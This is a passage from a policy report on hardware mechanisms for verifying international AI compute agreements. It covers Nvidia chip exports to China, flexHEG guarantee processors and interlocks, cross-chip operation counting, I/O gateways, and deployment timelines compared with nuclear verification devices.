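The H200 met much the same reception. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but a Commerce Department official quoted in July 2026 said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The same week, China objected to the chip measures that Congress was considering for the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

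By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Each company's American licence allowed it up to about 100,000, but it had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Meanwhile, Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market.

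In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and attributed the backlog to Beijing's reluctance to depend on American technology. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

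The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of these sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200. The stockpile may be smaller than reported, or many of the chips may have come through other sellers.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. These cards are less powerful and need no special exception from the export rules. The companies were willing to buy slower American chips but their government was holding back, and an inspector would need consent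 from both the companies and the government.

### When the buyer is the party being checked

The customers for the IAEA's cameras and the AVNG wanted them for verification, whereas a company that buys AI chips wants computing power. A chip that also sends information about the company to a foreign government is less attractive, and the company may look for another supplier.

This affects development time as well as sales. Nvidia added confidential computing late in the H100's design, but nobody at the company would be eager to add a function that late if it might drive customers away.

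Buyers would have less choice if every vendor had to include the function. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which Congress passed in October 1994, required American telephone companies to make their networks suitable for wiretaps and authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes. Customers disliked this at least as much as Clipper, but they could not easily find an exempt telephone company. The act took effect while Clipper was failing, although regulators extended the original four-year compliance deadline to mid-2000.

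An American law could cover every accelerator that American companies design, so Nvidia would not lose sales to AMD by complying. But the law would not bind Huawei or other Chinese chip makers, and it would give buyers in China, who can increasingly choose domestic chips, another reason to choose them.

A treaty that both states wanted could close that gap, because each government could require the function in the chips its own companies make. It would also change the host's incentives. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union could inspect American sites in return, which probably helps explain why it settled the dispute over CargoScan within weeks.

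But vendors would need to start work years before such a treaty existed, when they would have no legal duty to add the function and few customers asking for it. Even a rumour of it could reduce their sales in China. Unless a government paid for the early work, as the US government did with Clipper, vendors would probably leave most of the engineering until negotiations were well advanced.

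## Proposed chip hardware that rival states could trust

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a preliminary three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), chip hardware that could support a treaty. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes adding a small processor to AI accelerators to check how their owner uses them. The goal is treaty-grade hardware, which rival states could trust even though either might try to cheat or use it to spy.

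*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, argues that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can assure one another that nobody could break them. By mid-2026, researchers had published fairly detailed designs for hardware meant to provide that assurance and had built or simulated some of the parts, but apparently not a complete system.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

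The extra processor, called a guarantee processor, would check training runs inside the host's data centre and could report only a signed statement that a run had met an agreed rule. This limit on reporting resembles the AVNG's information barrier. The processor's designers could publish everything about it without revealing an accelerator company's trade secrets.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want the processor that checks the accelerator to be about as fast as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell chip, so that it could recalculate a sample of the accelerator's results. A processor as simple as Princeton's 6502 would be too slow. Inspectors could instead compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Engineers could also use FPGAs, which are chips with a regular structure that buyers configure after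 manufacture. Another option is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and act on the answer that at least two of them give.

In the strongest version of the design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock, where the guarantee processor can read it. This would greatly reduce inspectors' need to understand or trust the accelerator itself. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it, which gives the guarantee processor a record of which chips are working together.

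An interlock closer to the chip's core would cover more data but would have to work faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that on an H100, the encryption would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own for traffic to the wider network, about 3% for NVLink traffic, and about 11% for all traffic to and from the chip's memory.

An enclosure protects the hardware from physical interference. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors whether somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one also erases the secret keys or disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking past use. A promise about future use requires a tamper-responsive one, because a state willing to break its promise openly would not mind leaving traces. Either kind has to let heat escape from chips that can each give off 1,200 watts. Enclosing a whole rack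 would be easier than sealing every chip, but operators could not open the enclosure for repairs and might have to include spare accelerators.

"Flexible" in the name means that governments could change the rules after the hardware was in place. A guarantee processor would accept new rules only if at least k of n named parties had signed them. If two rival states both had to sign, neither could change the rules alone, but either could block a security fix.

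The rivals would still have to agree on a design. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think the states could start by reviewing an existing open design for a security chip, such as OpenTitan. But reviewers might miss a weakness that the original designers had planted, so suspicious states might insist on designing a new chip together and justifying each choice to one another. Luke wanted a similar process after the AVNG.

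If the rivals could not cooperate even that closely, each bloc could make its own processor to a common specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so the two propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie expect the enclosure to need closer cooperation than the processor, because physical security is a less developed science than cryptography.

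### Counting the operations in a training run

Petrie and Aarne work through one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. That number is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The count has to follow the data from chip to chip, because if each chip's operations were counted separately, a developer could present one large training run as several small, unrelated ones.

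1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor then starts a new session, with an identification number and a count of zero.
2. The processor counts the operations that its own accelerator performs.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the processor attaches a log. The log lists every session that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
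4. The receiving processor merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count for each session.
5. When a finished model leaves the cluster, a signed certificate goes with it, containing the log.

If Lᵢ(s) is the count that processor i holds for session s, then on receiving data from processor j it sets

Lᵢ(s) = max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s))

for every session, and the total for the data it now holds is the sum of Lᵢ(s) over all sessions.

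Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each accelerator kept only a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. With a separate entry for each accelerator, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators would take up about 28 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

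An accelerator might also keep working during a long data transmission, after the log has been sent. The processor therefore adds an allowance for this work in advance and stops the transmission if the accelerator exceeds it.

Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem, because it might contain the results of an earlier training run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect such data beforehand and certify its hash. The system could also accept only data whose hash was recorded months earlier. If it stopped every run at 10²⁶ operations and required a three-month wait before anyone could continue from the result, reaching 10²⁷ would take more than two years.

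The second step is the least settled. Petrie and Aarne assume that the processor can get an accurate local count, and suggest using the accelerator's performance counters, the program instructions sent to it, or its power use. The counters are reliable only if the accelerator reports its activity accurately, and the instructions only if it runs them as sent. Power use gives only an approximate figure. The bookkeeping between chips seems sound, but its totals can only be as accurate as the local counts.

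### Three places to put the hardware

A chip vendor could build the guarantee processor into the accelerator. This gives the best protection, since signals that stay inside a chip are hard to alter and nobody could easily leave the processor out of some chips. The vendor would have to reserve space in the design, share proprietary information and let outsiders examine at least the block that contains the processor. Every other vendor of leading accelerators would have to do the same. Vendors could not add the processor to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra 1–2% in cost under ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support.

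The second route is a modified network card, the part that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne think this card is the most promising component for an outside team to work on, because data-centre owners can already replace it. Amazon puts its own cards in racks of 72 Nvidia accelerators, and uses similar cards to keep its cloud customers' programs apart. Owners could fit a new card to existing accelerators without changing the accelerators' silicon.

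The design would still depend partly on the vendor, because the guarantee processor would need to read the accelerator's memory through the network card, which Nvidia's confidential-computing mode did not allow in April 2025. Speed matters too, as the newest cards handle 800 gigabits a second. Large cloud companies might also have to replace networking systems they had designed themselves. A network card handles only data that leaves a server or rack, which excludes NVLink traffic between accelerators in the same rack. For that traffic, the card would have to rely on memory readings that a host could more easily falsify.

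The third route puts the equipment outside the servers without changing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes power meters and other sensors whose readings inspectors could compare with the computing the host had declared. It also describes network taps, which copy the data passing between machines. The strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, but simpler ones could go into existing data centres.

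Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each message where a host might hide information, then computes a hash of the contents. Only the hashes go to the inspector, while the host keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the host has to produce the matching data and repeat the work in a separate facility that protects its secrets. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

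1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would find one about 96% of the time, however much data had passed through.

The gateway is useful mainly because the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters divide the light in the cables, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check what the other side's equipment is doing. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two. This design avoids much of the authentication problem that the AVNG project left unsolved.

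The gateway would work without chip vendors' agreement, and it could monitor accelerators of any make, including Chinese ones. The data centre's owner, however, would have to agree to inspectors watching for other connections, long-term storage of the data, and access to a second facility for the repeat calculations. The gateway is meant to stop the host from getting the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it does not stop the work itself.

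### Tampering, hidden functions and missing chips

O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attack by states among the problems still to solve. Petrie and Aarne largely agree, and think a state could probably defeat even the best protective enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate, though nobody had publicly broken the top-rated ones. In April 2025, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the main American standard for these enclosures.

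They reply that a cheating state would have to open thousands of devices without leaving a mark on any that inspectors later examined. By the formula above, if the host had tampered with 1% of its accelerators, inspectors who examined 300 at random would find at least one of the altered devices about 95% of the time. Ansari similarly argues for using tamper-evident hardware, on the model of IAEA inspections, rather than waiting for hardware that nobody can break into. This is a good answer for an agreement with regular inspections, provided the inspectors can recognise tampering, but it does not help with promises about future use.

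Another objection is that the accelerator might contain functions its maker has not disclosed. The main reply is that a hidden function would be of little use to a cheating host if the interlock prevented its results from leaving the enclosure unnoticed. The guarantee processor could also recalculate a random sample of the accelerator's work, but this would confirm the operations the host had declared and not necessarily reveal extra ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore want to combine several kinds of measurement, which a cheating host would have to keep consistent with one another.

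The guarantee processor could also have hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Duplicate processors from the two blocs would reduce this risk, and the gateway design mostly avoids it.

Chips outside the scheme are harder to deal with, because improving the device would not help. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with national intelligence agencies looking for any that are missing from it. They accept that some people would still have small amounts of unregistered computing power, but doubt that it would be enough to build the most powerful models.

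New chips are easier to control than chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors. Governments could therefore track production, or halt it if necessary. To find chips already sold, they could use satellites, which reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an agreement to fail. Delaying the governance feature would make the search harder, since every chip sold without it is one more to find or retrofit.

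### What engineers had built by 2026

The flexHEG study mentions one early prototype, which takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use but has no interlock. Ansari still listed on-chip counting of operations among the mechanisms that lacked working prototypes as of April 2026, and noted that nobody had published how much a guarantee processor would slow the accelerator down.

Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway's handling of network traffic in software, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. They point to existing equipment that performs the separate functions at or near the necessary speeds, so the gap probably reflects the simulation more than the design. But they did not build the device, and they say it needs testing by specialists in computer and physical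 security. They also did not solve the problem of information hidden in a model's ordinary output.

Companies were working on some of the other parts. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog, mentions existing security products from TamperSec and Earendil. Petrie and Aarne write that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using confidential computing to produce credible records of how a developer had trained a model. These records depend on the security of commercial chips, but they could help develop checks that later run on a guarantee processor.

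The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has set up a laboratory for this kind of hardware, with Petrie and Cankaya among its affiliates. It expected to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems after that. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030, but the 2027 target now looks unachievable.

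This work seems to involve little money so far. Petrie and Aarne say a major outside project would need $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank IFP, proposes a public research programme costing about $30 million over three years. IFP argues that companies are unlikely to build the technology without help, because no single firm has the right mix of skills and incentives and much of the benefit would go to the public.

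### How long the work might take

Several later papers rely on an estimate from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a broader study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers a system of special-purpose devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The table compares these estimates with the others.

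| Source | What the period covers | Estimate | Funding and vendor help | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Making on-chip security strong enough, mainly against tampering | 18 months to 4 years | Leading chip firms do the work; no budget given | Judgement |
| Ansari, citing the CNAS report | Wide deployment after that | 4 more years | Leading chip firms take part | Judgement, as far as Ansari explains it |
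| Petrie and Aarne | Building flexHEG into all leading chips and replacing older ones in frontier AI work | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Full vendor help, from the day the vendor starts | Rough guess for design; sales data for replacement |
| Petrie and Aarne | Deployment by retrofit or firmware | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | $10 million to $100 million; some help from vendors or operators | Judgement |
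| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Designing and testing one retrofittable flexHEG | Under 2 years | Strong political support; no budget given | Judgement |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Developing sensors outside the chip | 1 to 3 years, plus up to about 2 for mass production | Strong political support; physical access | Judgement |
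| IFP | A mature prototype, before industry takes over | 3 years | About $30 million; regular contact with vendors | Judgement |
| Harack and colleagues | Being able to verify rules on data-centre computing | "A few years"; a summary table assumes 5 | Serious effort and major investment | Judgement |
| Cankaya and colleagues | A demonstration gateway | A few months | A small team; no vendor help | Judgement, from the parts required |

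The CNAS estimate of 18 months to 4 years has changed meaning as other writers have repeated it. CNAS was estimating the time needed to secure the hardware of a module that would stop a chip from running without current firmware and, where required, a valid licence. It thought vendors could close the remaining gaps with moderate effort. Ansari uses the same figure for on-chip counting of operations, and more broadly for cryptographic proof of training, which raise separate research problems. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gave the same range for protecting a sealed AI module against states. The range had not shrunk in two and a half years, presumably because leading firms had not taken on the work at the scale CNAS had in mind.

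*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests taking about a year off the estimated time needed for the ideal version, though this adjustment is intuitive and quite uncertain. It estimates that basic checks through firmware updates would take months, but without strong security.

Only the replacement time in Petrie and Aarne's estimate rests on much data. They use figures from Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months, and conclude that an older generation stops being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. The rest of the range is 1 to 4 years for changing the designs. If total computing power doubles every D months and every new chip has the feature, the share without it after t months is at most

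2^(−t/D).

If computing power doubles every 10 months, the share without the feature falls to about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If doubling took 20 months, about 20% would still lack the feature after 3.9 years. The forecast for full coverage therefore depends on the AI boom continuing, which an agreement to restrain AI might prevent.

The estimate for mass-producing sensors may already be too low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumed that the world had at most a few million high-performance AI chips, but Epoch AI more recently counted 20.2 million. One sensor could cover many chips, but factories would probably still have to make more sensors than the paper's figure implies.

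Some of the estimates in the table also come from the same people. Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report and the flexHEG study and contributed to the study by Harack and colleagues. Two of Aarne's co-authors on the flexHEG study wrote the IFP proposal. Their agreement that development would take a few years is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. None of them had finished a comparable device when they made their estimates.

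Most of these periods cover engineering, manufacture or replacement, and include no separate time for a rival state's experts to examine and accept the result. Even without that time, Petrie and Aarne's range for built-in hardware would run from about September 2030 to late 2034 if vendors started in January 2027.

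## Which past timelines fit which AI chip features

Most forecasts of how long treaty-grade chip hardware will take rely on judgement, because nobody has finished a comparable device. Past projects offer a partial check, but their development times range from a few months to decades. Those times varied more with what the device had to do and whether anyone was waiting for it than with whether it was nuclear or commercial.

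### The cases side by side

The table has ten rows for the eight cases because two of the cases involve two devices each. The Hopper and A800 chip counts are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates.

| Device | Need stated | First working unit | First use | Number made | Cost | Customer | Who had to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CargoScan (INF Treaty) | December 1987 | January 1990 | March 1990 | 1 | Unknown | US government | United States and Soviet Union |
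| AVNG | 1996 | 2009 | None | 1 | Unknown | IAEA at first, then a US–Russian programme | Russia, United States and IAEA |
| UK–Norway device | 2007 | 2009 | None | At least 2 | Unknown | Two governments' research | Britain and Norway |
| Princeton 6502 device | By 2017 | By 2019 | None | Prototype only | $250 in parts | None | Nobody yet |
| IAEA cameras (NGSS) | About 2007 | Late 2009 | Between 2010 and 2014 | More than 1,200 | Unknown | IAEA | IAEA and host states |
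| Nvidia confidential computing | By 2018 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 3.6 million H100s and H200s by end of 2024 | Unknown | Cloud customers | Cloud customers |
| Location checks | 2024 | By 2025 | December 2025 | Over 100,000 chips enrolled | Estimates from under $1 million in all to $12.5 million a year | US government, indirectly | US regulators and chip owners |
| Clipper chip | 1992 | By April 1993 | 1993 | At most 15,000 telephone devices | $16–26 a chip | US government | Telephone users and police |
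| A800 (export version) | August 2022 | By November 2022 | November 2022 | About 121,000 | Unknown | Chinese companies | US regulators |
| FlexHEG | 2024 | None | None | None complete | $10–100 million (estimate) | Research funders | Rival states |

Six of the ten devices came into real use, while researchers designed the other four for agreements that did not exist. The six include both nuclear and commercial equipment, and their makers mostly adapted something they already had for a customer or regulator who wanted it soon. Ten hand-picked devices can't establish a rule, but the pattern suggests asking who needs a chip feature before asking how hard it is to build.

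Start dates are more reliable for the nuclear devices than for some chip features, because nuclear laboratories published papers about their early discussions, while Nvidia has not said when it began work on confidential computing or Fleet Intelligence. Some chip features may therefore have taken longer to develop than the known dates suggest.

### Five stages compared

Developers can settle requirements quickly when a rule sets a numerical limit. The October 2022 export rule gave Nvidia an exact limit for link speed, and the company confirmed a month later that it was selling the A800. Treaties tend to leave more technical details undecided. The INF parties needed two years after signing to agree on their equipment, and the AVNG's sponsors needed about five years to reach a contract.

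Waiting for requirements can also delay technology that is nearly finished. GAO reports that NNSA and its laboratories tested their least intrusive devices in a treaty-like exercise in 2021 and judged them ready to support a likely successor to New START, but engineers can't finish the work until negotiators set the requirements. The nuclear timelines are too long to be a good guide for a domestic rule about chips. They may be slightly too short for a treaty, because physicists already knew how to measure plutonium, while researchers have yet to agree on how to measure a training run.

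Nuclear engineering timelines are too long a guide to some parts of chip development and too short a guide to others. Nuclear teams were small and often waited for money, parts or permits, so their timelines overstate how long a chip vendor's engineers need for the work they do at their desks. But VNIIEF could simply replace its unreliable control circuits, whereas fixing a similar fault in a chip after tape-out can take months. American engineers built their second plutonium prototype in ten months, much less time than it takes to get a new circuit from requirements to a working accelerator on sale.

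Rivals will probably take longer to accept governance features in AI chips than they took to accept nuclear verification devices. Inspectors began using CargoScan a little over three months after the two sides signed the equipment memorandum, but the machine only measured a length. No device that processes secret data in software has completed both certification and authentication between rivals.

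The rivals would also be different. The United States and Russia had about 50 years of experience negotiating and carrying out nuclear arms control. Stakeholders told GAO that the United States and China have no history of such negotiations, and that China gives little priority to the transparency measures in agreements like New START. NNSA officials knew of no technical verification problem unique to China, so the extra time would mostly have political causes.

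Nuclear production timelines are far too slow to fit AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 28,000 A800s in the quarter it introduced the chip, more than 20 times the number of cameras the IAEA planned to replace over several years. Nuclear equipment can occasionally find a larger market too. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a cargo scanner at the Port of Tacoma as derived directly from the machine at Votkinsk. A civilian use like this can keep engineers working on a design after the treaty that paid for it has ended.

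The time needed to reach full coverage in the nuclear cases ranged from zero at Votkinsk's single gate to about ten years for the IAEA's cameras. Full coverage was not always necessary. New START allowed each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and inspectors visiting a missile base chose one missile to examine. Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers in 2022. Because the host did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, it could not safely lie about any of them. Inspectors could sample declared AI chips in the same way, but they would still need other means to find undeclared ones.

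### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

A feature that needs new silicon spreads only as companies install new chips. If total installed computing power grows by a factor g each year, and every new chip has the feature, the share without it after t years is

1/gᵗ.

The formula ignores retirements, so it holds the old chips constant while the total grows. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The table shows the share of the total without the feature at 2.5-fold growth and at three other rates.

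| Annual growth factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 1 (no growth) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 2.5 figure is the growth in sales, whereas the formula needs the growth of the whole stock, but the two are close enough for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a more recent figure of 2.6 times in a year. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate. For example, suppose sales of 2 units raise the stock from 1 unit to 3 in one year. Sales of 5 units the next year bring it to 8, 2.7 times as much, and sales of 12.5 the year after bring it to 20.5, 2.6 times as much.

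The bottom row of the table matters for treaties because an agreement that stopped sales of new AI chips would also stop coverage from growing, unless companies scrapped old chips or engineers could add the feature to them. A state that wants both a halt in chip sales and a feature built into new chips would have to get the feature into use before the halt.

Past experience fits the formula fairly well. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that new flagship Nvidia chips make up most of the installed Nvidia computing power within three years of release. But customers do not always use a new function right away. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) studied two ways of storing numbers more compactly, both of which needed support in the chip. Each took about three years to reach half of the AI models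 in the sample and up to five to become the default, even though both made training faster or more stable. A governance feature offers the customer no such benefit, so a law or treaty would have to require its use.

Nor will every new chip necessarily have the feature. If a fraction q of new computing power lacks it, the share without it after t years is

q + (1 − q)/gᵗ,

which never falls below q. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If new chips in China stayed outside the scheme and that proportion held, the share without the feature after three years of 2.5-fold growth would be 16% instead of 6.4%. If only Nvidia took part, with its current share of a little over 60%, about 44% would lack the feature. Google's own chips alone make this a serious gap, because shipments of them doubled in computing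 power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### The amount of computing without the feature

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two. Companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grew to 2.5 times its size during 2026, it would reach 50 million. The chips sold before 2026 would then make up about 40% of the total, but they would still amount to about 20 million H100 equivalents.

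If the first chips with a new feature went on sale at that point, the world would have about 780 million H100 equivalents three years later. Only 6.4% of them would lack the feature, but that is still about 50 million. For comparison, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and services.

The amount matters because training a dangerous model takes a certain quantity of computing, whatever fraction of the world's total that is. That quantity falls as developers find more efficient methods. Ansari notes that companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the largest training runs. If it can, old chips scattered among many owners would be more useful to a cheating state than one would expect from their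 locations.

If the same feature arrived a year later, the computing power permanently without it would rise to 125 million H100 equivalents, although the percentages in the years after its introduction would be the same.

### How long old chips remain useful

Only retirement reduces the amount, and estimates of a chip's life depend on its use. Epoch AI looked at the five modern designs that were no longer used in the largest training runs. The median time from a design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it in such a run was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. For all twelve designs in the analysis, including older ones, the median was 2.7 years. Petrie and Aarne's range for replacing old chips has the same end points, so it seems to depend on few designs.

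Chips can do other work after that. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts their useful life at one to three years. Nvidia's finance chief, however, said in late 2025 that accelerators shipped six years earlier were still fully in use, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). The dispute is mainly about how long chips stay profitable. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre with a limited electricity supply may replace a working chip because a newer one earns several times as much from the same power. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that the hardware can run for much longer than is economical.

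A government training a forbidden model would not care whether its chips were still profitable to rent out, and it might find retired chips easier to buy. For verification, a chip's useful life is therefore closer to its physical life than its economic one, and inspectors would want to see old chips destroyed, as they did with missiles under the INF Treaty.

Fast growth also means that most chips in use are fairly new. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, 60% of it is always less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. Of the computing power that lacked a feature when the feature was introduced, 84% would still be running four years later if chips last six years, but none would be if they last three. Software updates can also make old chips more productive. According to a note by the research firm Alpine Macro, cited in Fortune (2025), updates can make Nvidia's A100 two to three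 times as fast as it was originally.

### Three illustrative timelines

The next table estimates how long three kinds of feature might take, starting when a government first takes the need seriously. The software feature would help one country's regulator check companies, as location checks do. The silicon function would serve the same regulator but need new circuits. The treaty-grade device would be a separate part, accepted by two rival states, that sits beside the accelerator. Each entry gives a central assumption in months, with a plausible range in brackets.

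| Stage | Software for existing chips | New function in silicon | Treaty-grade device | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on requirements | 12 (3–31) | 12 (3–31) | 24 (12–60) | Export rule and Chip Security Act; INF and AVNG for the treaty |
| Engineer and test | 12 (6–24) | 18 (12–36) | 36 (18–48) | Published estimates; a guess for silicon |
| Get the device accepted | 6 (2–12) | 0 (done during production) | 24 (3–60) | Guesses, with CargoScan as the treaty minimum |
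| Wait for the next design freeze | 0 | 6 (0–12) | 0 | One generation a year |
| Design freeze to first sale | 0 | 18 (12–24) | 0 | Guess |
| Reach 90% of computing power | 6 (3–12) | 30 (25–68) | 24 (12–60) | Guess for software; growth formula for silicon; sensor estimates and IAEA cameras for the treaty |
| Total | 36 | 84 | 108 | |

The totals are three, seven and nine years, so work that began in January 2027 would reach 90% coverage around the start of 2030, 2034 and 2036 respectively. Readers with different assumptions can change any entry and add up the column again.

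The wait for a design freeze averages six months because engineers are equally likely to finish the function at any point in a yearly cycle. The time to reach 90% coverage in silicon comes from setting 1/gᵗ equal to 0.1, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g.

At 2.5-fold growth this is 30 months. It falls to 25 months with threefold growth and rises to 68 with 1.5-fold growth. The silicon column has no entry for software that arrives after the chip, because coverage can build up before the software is released. Nvidia had sold about 930,000 H100s and H200s with confidential-computing hardware by the end of 2023, before it formally released the software for it.

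Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most.

| Timeline | Most influential input | Total across its range | Next most influential | Total across its range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software for existing chips | Agreeing on requirements | 27–55 months | Engineering | 30–48 months |
| New function in silicon | Growth of computing power | 79–122 months | Agreeing on requirements | 75–103 months |
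| Treaty-grade device | Acceptance by both sides | 87–144 months | Requirements or installation (equal) | 96–144 months |

In each of the three timelines, another input affects the total more than engineering does. If AI tools halved the engineering time, the totals would fall to 30, 75 and 90 months. Starting the engineering while governments were still discussing requirements would save more time than that, up to 12 months for software or silicon and 24 for the treaty-grade device. The risk, which Luke described after the AVNG, is that engineers build something that does not suit the eventual agreement.

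Missing a design freeze adds 12 months to the silicon timeline, much less than a slowdown in the growth of computing power would. The delay matters more when measured by the number of chips without the feature. The first chips with the feature go on sale 54 months after the start. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 62 times as large by then, all of it without the feature, and a 12-month delay would raise that to 154 times. Growth is unlikely to stay that fast for so long, since annual investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI. Even at 1.5-fold growth a year, the stock would be about six times as large by the first sale.

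This is another reason to put a treaty-grade function in a separate part that technicians can add to existing servers. If vendors built it into accelerators instead, the last 24 months of that timeline would become 54 to allow for the design freeze, production and growth. The total would then be eleven and a half years, and older chips would still lack the function. A separate part could cover many of those chips, but technicians would have to install it faster than data centres bought new servers.

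The 60-month upper limit for acceptance is arbitrary. Rivals might never accept such a device, and a total in months can't include that possibility.

### What distorts the nuclear record

Leaving out projects that never reached an inspection makes development look quick. CargoScan took a little over two years to come into use, and the IAEA's cameras took between three and seven. But the AVNG still has no user 30 years after its sponsors took up the problem, the UK–Norway device has none after 19 years, and the Princeton device has none after about nine. The last three figures are minimums, because those projects could in principle still succeed. Across all five devices, the median time from need to use is at least nine years.

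That correction goes too far if it counts the idle decades as development time. For most of those years nobody was asking for the devices, and engineers had no treaty to work towards, so they were not really late. Counting those years would make a future chip programme look hopeless even if two governments urgently wanted it.

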